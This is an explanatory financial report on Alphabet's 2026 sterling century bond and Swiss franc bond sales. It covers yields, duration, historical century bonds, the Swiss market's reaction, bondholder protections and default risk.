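Alphabet sold £1 billion of a 100-year bond, which traders call a century bond, with a coupon of 6.125%. The banks had first expected to sell £750 million, according to TechRepublic's *Alphabet Launches Rare 100-Year Bond to Fund Massive AI Push*, but investors ordered about £9.5 billion. The bond yielded 6.050%, 120 basis points more than the benchmark in Alphabet's term sheet, the gilt due in October 2073.

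### What is £100 in 2126 worth today?

The 6.050% is on the gilt market's twice-yearly basis and equals 6.142% a year. At that rate, the £100 that Alphabet will repay in 2126 is worth this much in today's money:

100 / 1.06142^100 ≈ £0.26

The rest of the price, about £99.47, pays for the coupons. The first 12 years of coupons make up half of the bond's value, and everything Alphabet pays after 2076 accounts for about £5 of the price.

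Lenders can do well from the 100-year bond even if Alphabet doesn't survive until 2126. Like the owners of its 2058 bond, they mostly need it to keep paying for the first few decades. This weakens the most obvious objection to the bond, which is that Alphabet may not last that long. Song Jin Lee, a credit strategist at HSBC, said that it was hard to predict the AI industry five years ahead, "let alone in a hundred years". GlobalCapital points out that Google is only 27 years old and that the average company in the S&P 500 index lasts 15 years.

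The century bond behaves almost exactly like a perpetual bond, which pays interest forever and never returns the principal. The price of a perpetual bond is the annual coupon divided by the yield:

6.125 / 0.06142 ≈ £99.72

Alphabet's bond has the same price, to the penny, as an equivalent perpetual bond. A perpetual bond's duration, or sensitivity to changes in yield, is 1 divided by its yield. That gives 16.3 here, compared with 16.2 for Alphabet's bond.

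That is high, but much lower than the 100-year term suggests. The Daily Economy's *Why Do Investors Keep Buying Century Bonds?* quotes an estimate that a century bond gains 40–50% when long-term rates drop by one percentage point, while Alphabet's bond would gain about 19%. The estimate would fit a century bond with a coupon of 2.5–3%, because a lower coupon makes more of the bond's value depend on distant payments.

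### Why the spread looks so large

Alphabet's 2058 bond yielded 5.891%. The century bond therefore paid only 16 basis points more, although its spread over gilts was twice as wide. The two bonds have different benchmarks, and the gilt due in 2073 yielded 4.850%, well below the 5.291% on the gilt due in 2057. The 120 basis points break down as follows:

| Part of the spread | Basis points |
|---|---|
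| Spread of the 2058 bond over the 2057 gilt | 60 |
| Extra yield on the century bond | 16 |
| Difference between the 2057 and 2073 gilts | 44 |
| Total | 120 |

Alphabet pays about £1.6 million a year for the extra 16 basis points. That looks small for another 68 years because it is averaged over the whole life of the bond, and the reward for the later years is higher. The coupons up to 2058 are worth about £86.50 at the 2058 bond's annual yield of 5.98%. The remaining £13.20 or so of the price pays for everything after that. Invested at 5.98%, it would grow to about £85 by 2058, and a buyer who paid £85 for the bond then would earn about 7.2% a year until 2126.

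The 2073 gilt yields less than the 2057 gilt partly because its coupon is only 1.125% a year. The British government first sold it in early 2022, when long-term rates were still low. In February 2026 it cost about £31 per £100 of face value. The table compares it with Alphabet's two longest sterling bonds, using calculated prices.

| | Alphabet 2058 | Alphabet 2126 | Gilt 2073 |
|---|---|---|---|
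| Coupon | 5.875% | 6.125% | 1.125% |
| Yield | 5.891% | 6.050% | 4.850% |
| Price | £98.50 | £99.70 | £31 |
| Duration | 14.2 | 16.2 | 25.6 |
| Price change if the yield falls one point | +16% | +19% | +31% |
| Price change if the yield rises one point | −13% | −14% | −21% |

All three bonds gain more when yields fall than they lose when yields rise by the same amount. Traders call this convexity, and it is strongest for long bonds with low coupons. If yields were equally likely to rise or fall by one percentage point, the gilt would gain 5% on average and Alphabet's century bond about 2.7%. Investors bid up the gilt's price to get that advantage, which lowers its yield.

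Pension funds' demand for long bonds adds to the effect, because there are few very long gilts. Woolnough predicted that this demand would push yields on long gilts further below those on shorter ones (*Man wins £25,000 by betting on himself to reach 100*, an old blog post from the fund manager M&G). The demand has since weakened but not disappeared. Private investors also pay no capital gains tax on gilts, so some prefer gilts that pay little interest and deliver most of their return as a capital gain.

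Two Austrian century bonds that mature three years apart show how much the coupon can matter. The 2117 bond has a coupon of 2.1% and yielded 3.68% in February 2026, according to GlobalCapital. The 2120 bond has a coupon of 0.85% and was trading just below 30% of face value, according to Longport's *Alphabet issued a century-long pound bond for the first time*. That price implies a yield of only about 3.2%.

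The 120-basis-point spread therefore overstates what investors received for the risk of lending to Alphabet. The spread over the 2057 gilt was 76 basis points, close to the 70 that City AM reported over the 30-year gilt.

### Who wanted the bond?

Life insurers, pension funds and endowments are the natural buyers, as Nicholas Elfner of the investment firm Breckinridge Capital Advisors says in RTÉ's *Alphabet sells rare 100-year bond to fund AI expansion as spending surges*. Closed pension schemes have little use for such a long bond. Rob Skelton of First Actuarial told Gerrard that it could better suit British local authority schemes, which still admit new members.

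Piers Ronan of Truist Securities argues that buyers of the century bond take on little more duration risk than buyers of a 30-year bond, and the durations of 16.2 and 14.2 support this. But an insurer whose annuities end in the 2050s knows that Alphabet will repay the 2058 bond in full around that time. With the century bond, it would have to sell to another investor at the market price.

The columnist Marcus Ashworth, quoted in The Daily Economy, gives another reason to buy. A fund manager can combine a small amount of very long debt with ten-year bonds, which are easier to trade than 20- to 50-year ones, and reach the average duration the fund needs. Ten-year bonds have a duration of about 8. To raise the average to 10, a manager would have to put about 24% of the fund into Alphabet's century bond, or 32% into its 2058 bond. But putting 11% into the 2073 gilt would also raise the average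 to 10, so this is a better reason to buy a low-coupon gilt than to lend to Alphabet.

Some buyers were betting that interest rates would fall. Lana Vaselova of the bond data company Cbonds said the bond was attractive when rates seemed to be heading down because its price is extremely sensitive to them (Colliander, 2026, *Alphabets 100-årsobligation har problem redan efter fem månader*). According to GlobalCapital, these investors only need to believe they can sell the bond to someone who thinks Alphabet will exist in 2126, even if they don't think so themselves.

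The orders, worth 9.5 times the amount on sale, surely included many such short-term bids. Greg Venizelos, a strategist at the wealth manager St James's Place, told City AM that demand looked "solid rather than exceptional", because the bond was not trading at a notable premium after the sale. If investors had really wanted that much, those who missed out should have pushed the price up.

### Why would Alphabet sell it?

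Alphabet doesn't have to repay or replace this £1 billion loan until 2126. When its 2058 bond comes due, the company will have to find £1.25 billion or borrow it again at whatever rate lenders then demand. Avoiding that risk on the £1 billion costs Alphabet about £1.6 million a year. Jerry Wharton, who manages a cautious bond fund at Church House, calls century bonds "a borrower's dream" in FundCalibre's *406. Century bonds, AI debt and the case for staying short* (2026).

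Inflation will also shrink the real value of the repayment. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, £100 in 2126 will buy what about £8.50 buys today. Lenders expected inflation and asked for a coupon of more than 6%, so Alphabet gains from inflation only if it turns out higher than they expected.

If rates fall instead, Alphabet is stuck with an expensive loan, because the make-whole price removes the benefit of repaying early. For example, if it could borrow for a very long term at 4% in 2036, it would still be paying 6.125% on this bond, about £21 million a year more than on a new one. That is a trivial cost for Alphabet, and the century bond made up only about 4% of what it borrowed in those two days in February.

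The sale may also have been advertising. The investment blogger findvalue23, writing in *Study*, thinks Alphabet mainly wanted to signal that its business would last. Attention from investors is useful to a company that plans to borrow often, but Alphabet has not confirmed this motive, and cheap long-term money is enough to explain the sale.

### What happened to earlier century bonds?

In the past 40 years, borrowers have sold about 360 bonds with terms of 100 years or more, according to S&P data in City AM's *Will Alphabet’s century bond start a new trend?*. The busiest year was 1997, with around 40. The table shows what happened to some of the best-known. Prices are per 100 of face value in early 2026. The prices of company bonds are approximate and come from findvalue23.

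| Borrower | Year of sale | Coupon | Price or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disney | 1993 | 7.55% | Repaid early in 2023, at 103 |
| Coca-Cola | 1993 | 7.375% | 123.5 |
| IBM | 1996 | 7.125% | 122.5 |
| JC Penney | 1997 | 7.625% | Bankrupt in 2020 |
| Motorola | 1997 | 5.22% | 82.4 |
| Austria | 2017 | 2.1% | 58.6 |
| Austria | 2020 | 0.85% | About 30 |
| Norfolk Southern | 2021 | 4.1% | 68.7 |

These results depended mostly on interest rates at the time of sale. Lenders who locked in more than 7% in the 1990s did well because yields then fell for more than two decades. Those who accepted 1% or 2% from Austria, a very safe borrower, lost much of their money on paper when yields rose.

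Alphabet's lenders are better protected from rising yields than Austria's were. The yield on Austria's 2020 bond rose by about 2.3 percentage points, and its price fell by roughly 70%. The same rise would cut the price of Alphabet's bond by about 27%, still a heavy loss for a safe investment.

When Disney sold its bonds, William Gross of Piper Capital Management called the sale crazy in *The Wall Street Journal* and told readers to "look at the path of Coney Island over the last fifty years", according to *The Determinants of Long‐Term Corporate Debt Issuances*. Disney paid interest for 30 years and then used its right to repay the bonds early.

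Critics fear a failure like that of the department store chain JC Penney, but even its lenders got their money back. Someone who paid $100 for the bond in 1997 had collected about $175 in interest by the time the company went bankrupt. If they recovered nothing more, they still earned over 5% a year. They would have done better with 30-year US Treasury bonds, which yielded 6.6% when JC Penney sold its bond.

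Motorola's $300 million bond is the closest precedent, because news reports describe Alphabet's as the first century bond from a technology company since Motorola's. City AM notes that Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial control systems and software, arguably has a better claim to be the last one before Alphabet, with a $200 million bond from 1998. Motorola was a leading maker of mobile phones in 1997, but it later lost that position and split in two. Google bought the phone business in 2012. The other half, Motorola Solutions, still had $93 million of the century bond on its books at the end of 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Debt and Credit Facilities*.

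Motorola probably sold its 5.22% bond far below face value. At a price of about $75, the bond would have yielded 7%. Findvalue23 instead takes the 5.22% coupon as a sign that investors thought the company safer than the US government, which is much less likely.

Argentina shows what can go wrong with a weaker borrower. It sold a century bond in dollars in 2017, defaulted in 2020 and gave its creditors new bonds worth about 55 cents for each dollar owed.

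Only three borrowers had sold century bonds in sterling before Alphabet. According to Fedorova's *100-year bonds*, the French energy company EDF was the first, in January 2014, at a yield of 6.1%. EDF received orders for £4 billion and raised £1.35 billion. Portfolio Adviser asked why anyone would buy a bond that was likely to trade below face value for most of its life. But yields fell for most of the next six years, so the bond was almost certainly worth more than face value for much of that time.

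The University of Oxford and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, borrowed when rates were much lower. Oxford sold £750 million of century bonds in 2017, and City AM reported in February that their price had fallen by more than two-thirds in five years. Wellcome sold its own in 2018 at 2.517%, according to GlobalCapital's *Balls of steel, or crystal?*. At the yield Alphabet paid, £100 of Wellcome's debt would be worth about £41, though its actual price is probably higher because investors accept lower yields on low-coupon bonds. Neither borrower is in financial trouble, and their lenders lost money only because interest rates rose.

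### Do century bonds mark market tops?

Bond fund managers Alex Ralph of Nedgroup Investments and Simon Prior of Premier Miton raised objections to Alphabet's sale, including that century bonds tend to appear at market tops. On this view, lenders agree to lend for 100 years only when they are overconfident or desperate for yield. Wharton adds that it takes "almost a new batch of investors" to buy century bonds, because the previous batch remembers its losses.

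The record only partly supports this. US companies sold the most century bonds in 1996 and 1997, but American share prices kept rising until 2000, and buyers of the bonds did well for two decades. Companies also rushed to sell the bonds because the US Treasury had proposed in December 1995 to stop them from deducting interest on bonds longer than 40 years from their taxable income.

The next wave began in 2010, when the railway company Norfolk Southern and the Dutch bank Rabobank sold century bonds within weeks of each other, according to Euromoney's *US long bonds*. Euromoney's *Long duration bonds* reported that by May 2011, Justin D'Ercole of Barclays Capital saw signs of "the end of a bull market that started in the early 1990s". But long-term US yields kept falling, with interruptions, for about nine more years, until 2020.

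GlobalCapital cites Rabobank's bond as an example of a peak in the credit cycle, because the bank lost its AAA rating from S&P in November 2011. That is a strange example, since credit markets had crashed in 2008 and were recovering when Rabobank borrowed.

The sales between 2017 and 2021 fit the claim best, since bond prices collapsed in 2022. But the first buyers could have sold at a large profit before then. Austria sold its second century bond in June 2020 at a yield of 0.88%, according to Stevenson's *Why would anyone ever buy a 100-year bond?*. At that yield, the bond it had sold in 2017 for about €100 was worth roughly €180. An investor who took the 2017 sale as a warning would have avoided the crash but missed that gain.

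Century bonds are also more common than the claim implies. An average of nine are issued each year, so almost any date, whether or not it is a market peak, will have one shortly before it. To show that they predict a fall, you would have to show that markets fall more often after years with unusually many century bonds than after years with few.

A broader version of the idea has better evidence. Baker, Greenwood and Wurgler (2003) found that bond returns tended to be poor after periods when long-term debt made up a large share of US companies' total new debt. Much of this pattern came from conditions anyone could observe at the time, such as inflation and the gap between short-term and long-term rates. Companies borrow for longer when long-term debt looks cheap, and lenders often earn low returns on that debt.

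This reasoning applies less to Alphabet's bond than to Austria's, because a 6% yield is not low by the standards of the past 20 years. But the extra yield that companies paid over governments was low in February. GlobalCapital described these credit spreads as at record lows or at levels last seen before 2008. If the century bond marked a top, it was more likely in investors' willingness to lend to technology companies than in bond prices generally.

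### The price since February

The bond's price has fallen since the sale, mostly because gilt prices fell. On 23 July 2026 it dropped below 90% of face value for the first time, to 89.978%, according to Eastmoney's *Alphabet百年债首次跌破面值九成 超大规模云服务商债券信用利差走阔* (2026). That was almost 10% less than investors paid in February, but they had also earned about £2.70 of interest on each £100, so their overall loss was about 7%.

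At that price the bond yields about 6.8% a year. On the gilt market's basis the yield is 6.70%, up from 6.05% at the sale. Eastmoney reports that the spread over the benchmark reached a high of 139.8 basis points. If that was the spread on 23 July, about 20 basis points of the rise in yield came from a wider spread and about 45 from a higher gilt yield.

The 30-year gilt yield provides a rough check. According to Wharton, it reached 5.78% that day, about 49 basis points above the 2057 gilt's yield in February. The two estimates together suggest that rising gilt yields caused 70–75% of the rise in the bond's yield, or £7.00–£7.50 of the nearly £10 fall in its price. Doubts about Alphabet and its industry account for most of the remaining £2–3.

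The war in Iran led investors to expect more inflation. Lyon (2026) writes in *Milestone Alphabet century bond already under pressure* that British government debt fell especially sharply because the country imports much of its energy and has high electricity costs. In July investors also worried about how much the new prime minister would spend. These concerns had little to do with Alphabet, and a century bond from almost any borrower would have fallen too.

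The wider spread reflects growing doubts about the hyperscalers. Michael Teig, a credit strategist at the bank UniCredit, wrote on 23 July that the widening had revived a debate about whether their business models were viable with such large capital expenditure. The week before, according to Wharton, Amazon had received orders for only 1.6 times the $25 billion of dollar bonds it was selling.

Eastmoney also reports that the bond could lose nearly 15 pence for each further percentage point of yield. That figure is probably the bond's duration, by then about 14.7% of the price, mistaken for an amount in pence. A further one-point rise in yield would lower the price by about 11.5 pence.

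If the yield on the 2073 gilt rose as much in August as 30-year gilt yields did, and Alphabet's spread stayed near 140 basis points, the century bond was worth about £87 by then. At that price, a new buyer would have earned about 7% a year.

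## How did the Swiss market absorb CHF 3.055 billion?

Investors bought all five franc bonds on 10 February and paid for a large part of them by selling Swiss government bonds. Other companies' borrowing costs rose slightly for a short time. Three months later Amazon borrowed almost as much in the Swiss market, and by the end of October the year was already the market's busiest on record.

### Who borrows and lends in francs?

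At the end of July 2026, borrowers owed CHF 697 billion on franc bonds, according to SIX Swiss Exchange.

| Borrower | CHF billions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pfandbrief institutions | 205.0 | 29% |
| Banks | 178.4 | 26% |
| Swiss federal government | 80.6 | 12% |
| All others | 232.9 | 33% |

Pfandbriefe are mortgage-backed bonds that two specialist institutions issue to fund Swiss banks' home loans. The last row includes cantons, cities and supranational organisations, so companies outside banking owe at most about CHF 170 billion. Alphabet's sale equalled 0.4% of the whole market and at least 1.8% of the debt owed by those companies.

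The main lenders are Swiss pension funds, insurers, banks and the banks' private clients. Most have obligations or living costs in francs, so they want assets in francs too. They could buy Alphabet's dollar bonds and fix the exchange rate with a swap, but that removes most of the extra interest. At the invented swap rates used earlier, the three-year dollar bond would have paid a Swiss investor about 0.55% in francs, compared with 0.43% on the franc bond. Many pension funds and private clients would accept about a tenth of a percentage point less to avoid managing a swap.

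Foreign borrowers have used the market for decades. Tax is one reason investors like their bonds. A Swiss company has to withhold 35% of the interest on its bonds. Swiss residents can reclaim this tax by declaring the income, but foreign clients of Swiss banks often recover only part of it. The rule does not apply to bonds from foreign companies.

Before 2026, most foreign sales were small. GlobalCapital's *Switzerland could be the next feeding ground for hungry hypers* (2026) describes the market as a niche where international borrowers could find a few more lenders and save a little money. Foreign borrowers listed CHF 27.4 billion of franc bonds in 2025, or 29% of the total, according to SIX Swiss Exchange. They included the US companies Thermo Fisher, Caterpillar and Danaher. Alphabet's sale was 2.4 times as large as Danaher's, which raised CHF 1.25 billion in five tranches in October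 2025.

SIX Swiss Exchange also runs the Swiss Bond Index, which many Swiss funds follow and which includes only bonds listed there.

### Why are franc yields so low?

The Swiss National Bank (SNB) had cut its policy rate by 1.75 percentage points since the start of 2024 (Tschudin and Moser, *Bank funding costs*, 2025). The rate was 0% when Alphabet sold its bonds, and the SNB kept it there in March (Schlegel, Martin and Tschudin, *Introductory remarks, news conference*, 2026). In May, economists expected the rate to stay at 0% in June and possibly for another year (Trading Economics, *Swiss 10-Year Bond Yield Steady After SNB Decision*, 2026).

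The SNB can keep its rate this low because Swiss prices barely rise. Inflation was 0.3% in March and 0.6% in April, even with a war pushing up petrol prices. The strong franc holds inflation down by making imports cheaper. The dollar lost 13% against the franc in 2025, partly because investors buy francs when they worry about the rest of the world. Higher Swiss interest rates would attract still more investors. In March the SNB said it was more willing to intervene in the currency market against a "rapid and excessive appreciation" of the franc.

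Lenders therefore earn very little on safe franc debt. The ten-year Swiss government bond yielded about 0.41% in mid-March, according to Trading Economics' *Swiss 10-Year Bond Yield at Over 2-Week High* (2026). The SNB expected inflation to average 0.5% this year. If inflation stayed at that level, the bond's holder would lose a little purchasing power every year.

Swiss law requires pension funds to credit at least 1.25% a year to the compulsory part of their members' savings, and the Swiss government bond yields less than that. Alphabet's ten-year bond pays 1.2525%, which just covers it. A fund that moved CHF 100 million from the government bond to Alphabet's would earn about CHF 840,000 more a year by lending to a borrower rated one or two steps below the top grade.

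Banks had a different reason to buy. The SNB pays them its policy rate, 0%, on deposits up to a threshold and 0.25 percentage points less, or −0.25%, on anything above it. A bank with CHF 100 million above the threshold loses CHF 250,000 a year, while the same money earns CHF 427,000 in Alphabet's three-year bond.

### From 2.45 billion to 3.055 billion

*Alphabet Launches Bonds in Sterling, Swiss Francs Amid Huge Demand* (Miller, 2026) reports that the banks offered at least CHF 2.45 billion of bonds on the morning of the sale. They later raised the minimum to CHF 2.75 billion and finally sold CHF 3.055 billion, about a quarter more than the original minimum. The sterling sale grew by 22% over the same day.

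The last increase took Alphabet past the record of CHF 3 billion, held by the Swiss drug company Roche. The margin was only CHF 55 million, so the deal may have been sized to beat the record. But Roche is one of the best-known companies in Switzerland, while Alphabet had never sold a franc bond before. None of Alphabet's tranches reached CHF 1 billion, the size at which bankers call a foreign borrower's bond a Matterhorn. The largest was CHF 905 million.

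Alphabet and its banks have not published the spreads, the size of the franc order book or its split between the five maturities. Petra Tschudin of the SNB spoke of "large interest" from investors but gave no figure, according to Bloomberg's *SNB Touts Record Number of New Bonds and Issuers on Swiss Market* (2026).

*The AI impact on investment grade, high yield, and Swiss bond markets* (2026), by the bond team at Swiss asset manager Vontobel, forecast that the ten-year franc swap rate would move between 0.40% and 0.65%. If the rate was already in that range on 10 February, Alphabet's ten-year bond paid an estimated 60 to 85 basis points over it. The German state bond described earlier implies a five-year swap rate of about 0.23%. Allowing for the extra year, Alphabet paid around 60 basis points over swaps on its six-year bond, compared with 14 for the German state.

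Part of that spread was unrelated to Alphabet. Tschudin and Moser found that Swiss banks' funding costs had risen relative to swap rates because investors wanted more compensation for holding bonds that are hard to sell quickly, while compensation for default risk had not changed. The study covers banks, but investors probably want more compensation for a technology company's illiquid bonds too.

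In Amazon's Swiss sale in May, the banks increased the size several times, but the spreads on all six tranches settled near the middle of the ranges they had first suggested, according to Bloomberg. In London four months later, Amazon's banks narrowed every spread by 15 to 17 basis points from the opening guidance. Amazon seems to have used the strong Swiss demand mainly to borrow more, and Alphabet, whose total also grew, seems to have done the same.

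### Why were the franc bonds so much shorter?

Alphabet raised 53% of its francs from three- and six-year bonds, compared with 36% of its sterling. The franc tranches get smaller as maturities lengthen. The yields and durations below assume that investors paid face value. The fourth column divides each increase in yield by the number of additional years.

| Term | Share of the money | Yield | Extra yield per added year (basis points) | Duration |
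|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 29.6% | 0.43% | – | 3.0 |
| 6 years | 22.9% | 0.89% | 15 | 5.8 |
| 10 years | 18.8% | 1.25% | 9 | 9.3 |
| 15 years | 14.9% | 1.58% | 7 | 13.3 |
| 25 years | 13.7% | 1.87% | 3 | 19.8 |

The six-year bond paid more than twice the interest rate of the three-year one, while going from 15 years to 25 added less than 0.3 percentage points. Vontobel preferred shorter corporate bonds because they offered extra yield without exposing the holder to large price swings when spreads change.

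Swiss pension funds also have less need for very long bonds than British ones. A British scheme's obligations grow when market yields fall, and long bonds offset that. A Swiss fund's board chooses the interest rate it uses to value pensions and changes it only occasionally, so a fall in market yields doesn't immediately raise the fund's reported obligations.

The franc bonds are more sensitive to interest rates than their maturities suggest. The 25-year bond has a duration of 19.8, compared with 16.2 for the 100-year sterling bond, so the same rise in yields would lower its price more. Interest on the franc bond is so low that the repayment in 2051 makes up about 63% of its value today. The final repayment on the 100-year bond makes up only 26p of each £100 of value today. The average duration of the whole franc issue is about 8.7, not far below the sterling issue's 10, although the sterling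 bonds run three times as long on average.

Alphabet raised 29% of its francs at 15 and 25 years, while bonds with more than ten years to run accounted for only 11% of trading on the exchange's order book in July. This suggests the sale was not especially short-dated by Swiss standards, though turnover is an imperfect guide to what investors own because long-term holders rarely trade.

The size of each tranche depended on how much Alphabet chose to sell as well as on demand. It sold far less of the sterling century bond than investors had ordered, and it may have limited the longer franc tranches too. It had plenty of long-term debt from the dollar and sterling sales, and if it planned to swap the francs into dollars, shorter swaps were easier to arrange.

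### What did investors sell to buy Alphabet's bonds?

Buyers of Alphabet's bonds sold Swiss government bonds. Vontobel reports that the selling raised the ten-year government yield by about 15 basis points relative to the swap rate. If the swap rate did not move, the price of a ten-year government bond fell by about 1.5%, more than three years' interest at a yield of 0.41%.

A CHF 3 billion sale could push down federal bond prices because Switzerland has so little government debt. Federal bonds total CHF 81 billion, just 12% of the franc bond market, and many holders keep theirs until maturity. The bonds had also been unusually expensive. Vontobel calls their earlier prices "stretched" and describes the fall as a return to normal, so Alphabet's sale probably set off a correction that could have come anyway.

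Other companies were less affected. Spreads on A-rated franc bonds widened by 5 to 10 basis points and then recovered. A company borrowing CHF 200 million when spreads were widest would have paid CHF 100,000–200,000 more a year. Even so, the reaction was clearer than any in the sterling market.

Alphabet's Swiss franc bond sale did not make investors choosier. By March, borrowers were again selling new bonds at yields equal to or below those on their existing ones, and Vontobel warned its clients about paying too much. When government bonds yield almost nothing, fund managers find it hard to turn down an extra 0.2 percentage points.

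### Did the boom arrive?

Two weeks after Alphabet's sale, Christian Spahn, who runs franc bond sales at Deutsche Bank, told Bloomberg that companies could sell more than CHF 25 billion of franc bonds in 2026. Swissinfo reported that they had already sold CHF 5.5 billion, about 40% more than the 2025 pace. Alphabet accounted for CHF 3.055 billion of that, and without its sale companies would have been almost 40% behind the 2025 pace.

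More foreign borrowers did come. The table lists some of the best-known.

| Month | Borrower | What it sold |
|---|---|---|
| February | Air Liquide, French industrial gases | First franc bonds, in three tranches |
| March | E.ON, German energy | Green bonds of CHF 250 million and CHF 135 million |
| April | Mondelez, US snacks | CHF 325 million due in 2029, among others |
| May | Amazon | CHF 2.82 billion in six tranches |
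| June | Novo Nordisk, Danish drugs | First franc bonds, for at least CHF 1 billion |
| October | VIA Outlets, Dutch shopping centres | First franc bonds |

The Novo Nordisk entry comes from *Primärmarkt im Juni* (2026), a monthly review on the Swiss finance site finews.ch. The site's *Primärmarkt im September* (2026) reports that turbulence abroad drove more foreign borrowers to Switzerland that month, three of them for the first time.

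The exchange's listing figures, in billions of francs, show how far the balance shifted. They include banks and governments as well as companies.

| Period | Foreign borrowers | Swiss borrowers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2024 | 20.7 | 68.7 | 89.4 |
| All of 2025 | 27.4 | 67.9 | 95.3 |
| January–July 2025 | 17.4 | 42.1 | 59.5 |
| January–July 2026 | 29.5 | 36.2 | 65.7 |

By the end of July, foreign borrowers had listed more than in the whole of 2025. A news report from October, *Franken-Anleihenmarkt boomt dank US-Techkonzernen* (2026), credits US technology companies with the boom. That is about right for the market as a whole, which grew by CHF 6.2 billion in the first seven months, because Alphabet and Amazon together sold CHF 5.9 billion. But it explains only part of the increase in foreign borrowers' listings, which would still have risen by 36% without the two companies.

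Franc bond sales in 2026 had passed the previous annual record by the end of October, according to finews.ch's *Primärmarkt im Oktober* (2026). If finews.ch counts sales the same way the exchange does, the total was by then more than CHF 95 billion. These figures do not show whether Spahn's forecast for companies came true, but he was right that most of the growth would come from abroad.

In February, GlobalCapital asked whether Swiss investors would keep accepting such huge sales or become more cautious as their number grew. Amazon completed its franc sale in May, but no hyperscaler appears to have tried one of that size since, and Alphabet does not appear to have returned to the franc market. The market slowed in November, when spreads widened and both borrowers and investors held back, according to finews.ch's *Primärmarkt im November* (2026).

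### Were Swiss borrowers crowded out?

Swiss borrowers listed CHF 5.9 billion less in the first seven months of 2026 than a year earlier, while foreign borrowers listed CHF 12.1 billion more. About 70% of the Swiss decline came in January, before Alphabet sold its bonds, so crowding out by Alphabet does not explain most of it. Subtracting February from the two-month totals published by SIX Swiss Exchange gives Swiss listings of about CHF 4.0 billion in January 2026, down from CHF 8.2 billion in January 2025.

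In February, when Alphabet issued its bonds, the value of Swiss listings was only 11% lower than a year earlier. The number of Swiss listings fell more sharply, from 25 to 17, but it had fallen at almost the same rate in January.

Small Swiss borrowers could also raise money while a much larger company was selling bonds. In the week of Amazon's sale, the utility Energie 360°, a hospital in Lucerne and the cantonal bank of Aargau all sold green bonds, according to GlobalCapital's *Domestic issuers shine in Swiss francs as Amazon brings blockbuster* (2026). Swiss borrowers were especially active in October and pushed the year's total to a record.

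Some Swiss companies may still have postponed a bond sale by a week or two, or paid a few basis points more in February. Monthly totals are too coarse to show this, and they combine company bonds with those of the federal government and the Pfandbrief institutions, whose borrowing depends on the budget and on mortgages.

### How have the bonds traded?

Most buyers seem to have kept their bonds. In July, order-book turnover in Alphabet's ten-year bond was only about 1% of the issue. Amazon's six-year bond was the fourth most traded in June, with turnover of about 1.5% of the issue, according to SIX Swiss Exchange. Much more trading takes place outside the order book, but the exchange's monthly reports do not break it down by bond. They also do not include prices.

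General interest rates probably had little effect on the bonds' prices in the spring. The ten-year Swiss government yield was about 0.41% in mid-March and just below 0.39% in early May. Yields then rose sharply around the world, and by the end of September long-term US yields were at their highest in more than two decades. Swiss yields also rose but remained far below those abroad, according to *Global Bond Sell-Off Spreads* (2026). Because yields had risen and spreads were wider in November, Alphabet's longer franc bonds were probably worth less than face value by December.

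Even a small rise in yields matters when the coupon is so low. If the yield on the ten-year bond rises by 0.1 percentage points, its price falls by about CHF 0.93 per CHF 100, or nine months of interest. On the 25-year bond, the same rise causes a loss of slightly more than a year's interest. On Alphabet's 2058 sterling bond, the loss would be about three months' interest.

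## What risks did the British and Swiss lenders take on?

The biggest risk was that Alphabet would keep borrowing, which would lower the price of its existing bonds. Default was a much smaller risk, at least for the next few years. The bonds' terms give lenders little protection against either risk.

### What can the lenders stop?

The borrower is Alphabet Inc., the parent company. Google and the other subsidiaries run most of the business but have not guaranteed the bonds. The bonds are therefore structurally subordinated, meaning that in a bankruptcy each subsidiary's creditors would have first claim on its assets, and the parent's lenders would share whatever was left.

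Suppose, with invented figures, that the subsidiaries' assets are worth $180 billion. The subsidiaries owe their own creditors $100 billion, and the parent owes bondholders $150 billion and has no other assets. The subsidiaries' creditors collect their full $100 billion first, leaving $80 billion for the bondholders, or about 53 cents for each dollar owed. If all the creditors ranked equally, each would get 72 cents per dollar.

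Alphabet told buyers of the sterling bonds that its subsidiaries had no long-term debt at the end of 2025 and only $2.5 billion of finance leases, which accountants treat much like loans. In March it bought Intersect, a renewable energy developer with $1.2 billion of debt. The bonds' terms do not prevent the subsidiaries from borrowing far more.

Alphabet itself can also borrow without limit. The indenture, the 2016 contract that governs the sterling bonds, sets no cap on new bonds and no minimum for cash, profit or net worth. Alphabet may pledge data centres to new lenders, who would have first claim on them, and may spend any amount on dividends and share buybacks. If it borrowed another $50 billion in the example and lost the money, the same $80 billion would have to cover $200 billion of debt, and bondholders would get 40 cents on the dollar.

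Unlike some corporate bonds, Alphabet's do not allow holders to sell them back if another company takes over the borrower. If Alphabet merges into another company, that company must be American and must take on the debt. A similar rule covers transfers of substantially all of Alphabet's assets, but not sales for cash. As worded, the clause would allow Alphabet to sell its businesses for cash, keep the debt and pay the money to shareholders, although courts can sometimes reverse payments that leave a company unable to pay its creditors.

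The lenders' strongest rights begin when Alphabet misses a payment. Alphabet is in default if it pays interest 30 days late, fails to repay the principal on time, goes bankrupt, or breaks another promise and does not fix the problem within 90 days of a written notice. After a missed payment, holders of 25% of a bond (£250 million of the century bond) can demand immediate repayment of the whole bond. The standard list of defaults does not include a missed payment on a different bond, so owners of the 2058 bond could not demand repayment just because Alphabet had failed to repay the 2032 bond.

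A majority of holders can agree to change many of the terms, but a strong protection limits that power. The majority cannot cut a holder's interest or principal, or delay repayment of the principal, without that holder's consent.

The sterling bonds have no sinking fund, so Alphabet does not have to retire part of each bond every year or set money aside to repay it. Unless Alphabet repays early, the full principal of each bond falls due on a single day.

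The franc bonds have a separate offering document, so their detailed protections may differ. But Alphabet says all its bonds rank equally, so a Swiss lender would have the same priority for repayment as a British one.

Highly rated companies can usually borrow on such loose terms because lenders rely on the borrower's finances instead. That is reasonable for a loan that ends in 2029 but riskier for one that ends in 2058, because lenders can do little except sell if Alphabet's finances weaken before then.

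### How likely is a default?

Moody's rating of Aa2 is two steps below its top grade, and S&P's AA+ is one step below. The coupons are fixed, so lenders would not receive extra interest after a downgrade.

Alphabet is unlikely to run out of money soon. At the end of June, its long-term debt had a face value of $101.1 billion, and it held $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities. Only about $2 billion of its bonds were due within a year.

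Some of that reserve is shares that had risen in value, so it could shrink just when lenders needed it. Alphabet also held $131.5 billion of investments without a public market, mostly in one private company. Alphabet does not name the company, but these investments gained about $114 billion in six months, which suggests it is an AI developer. Rijo reports that Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter.

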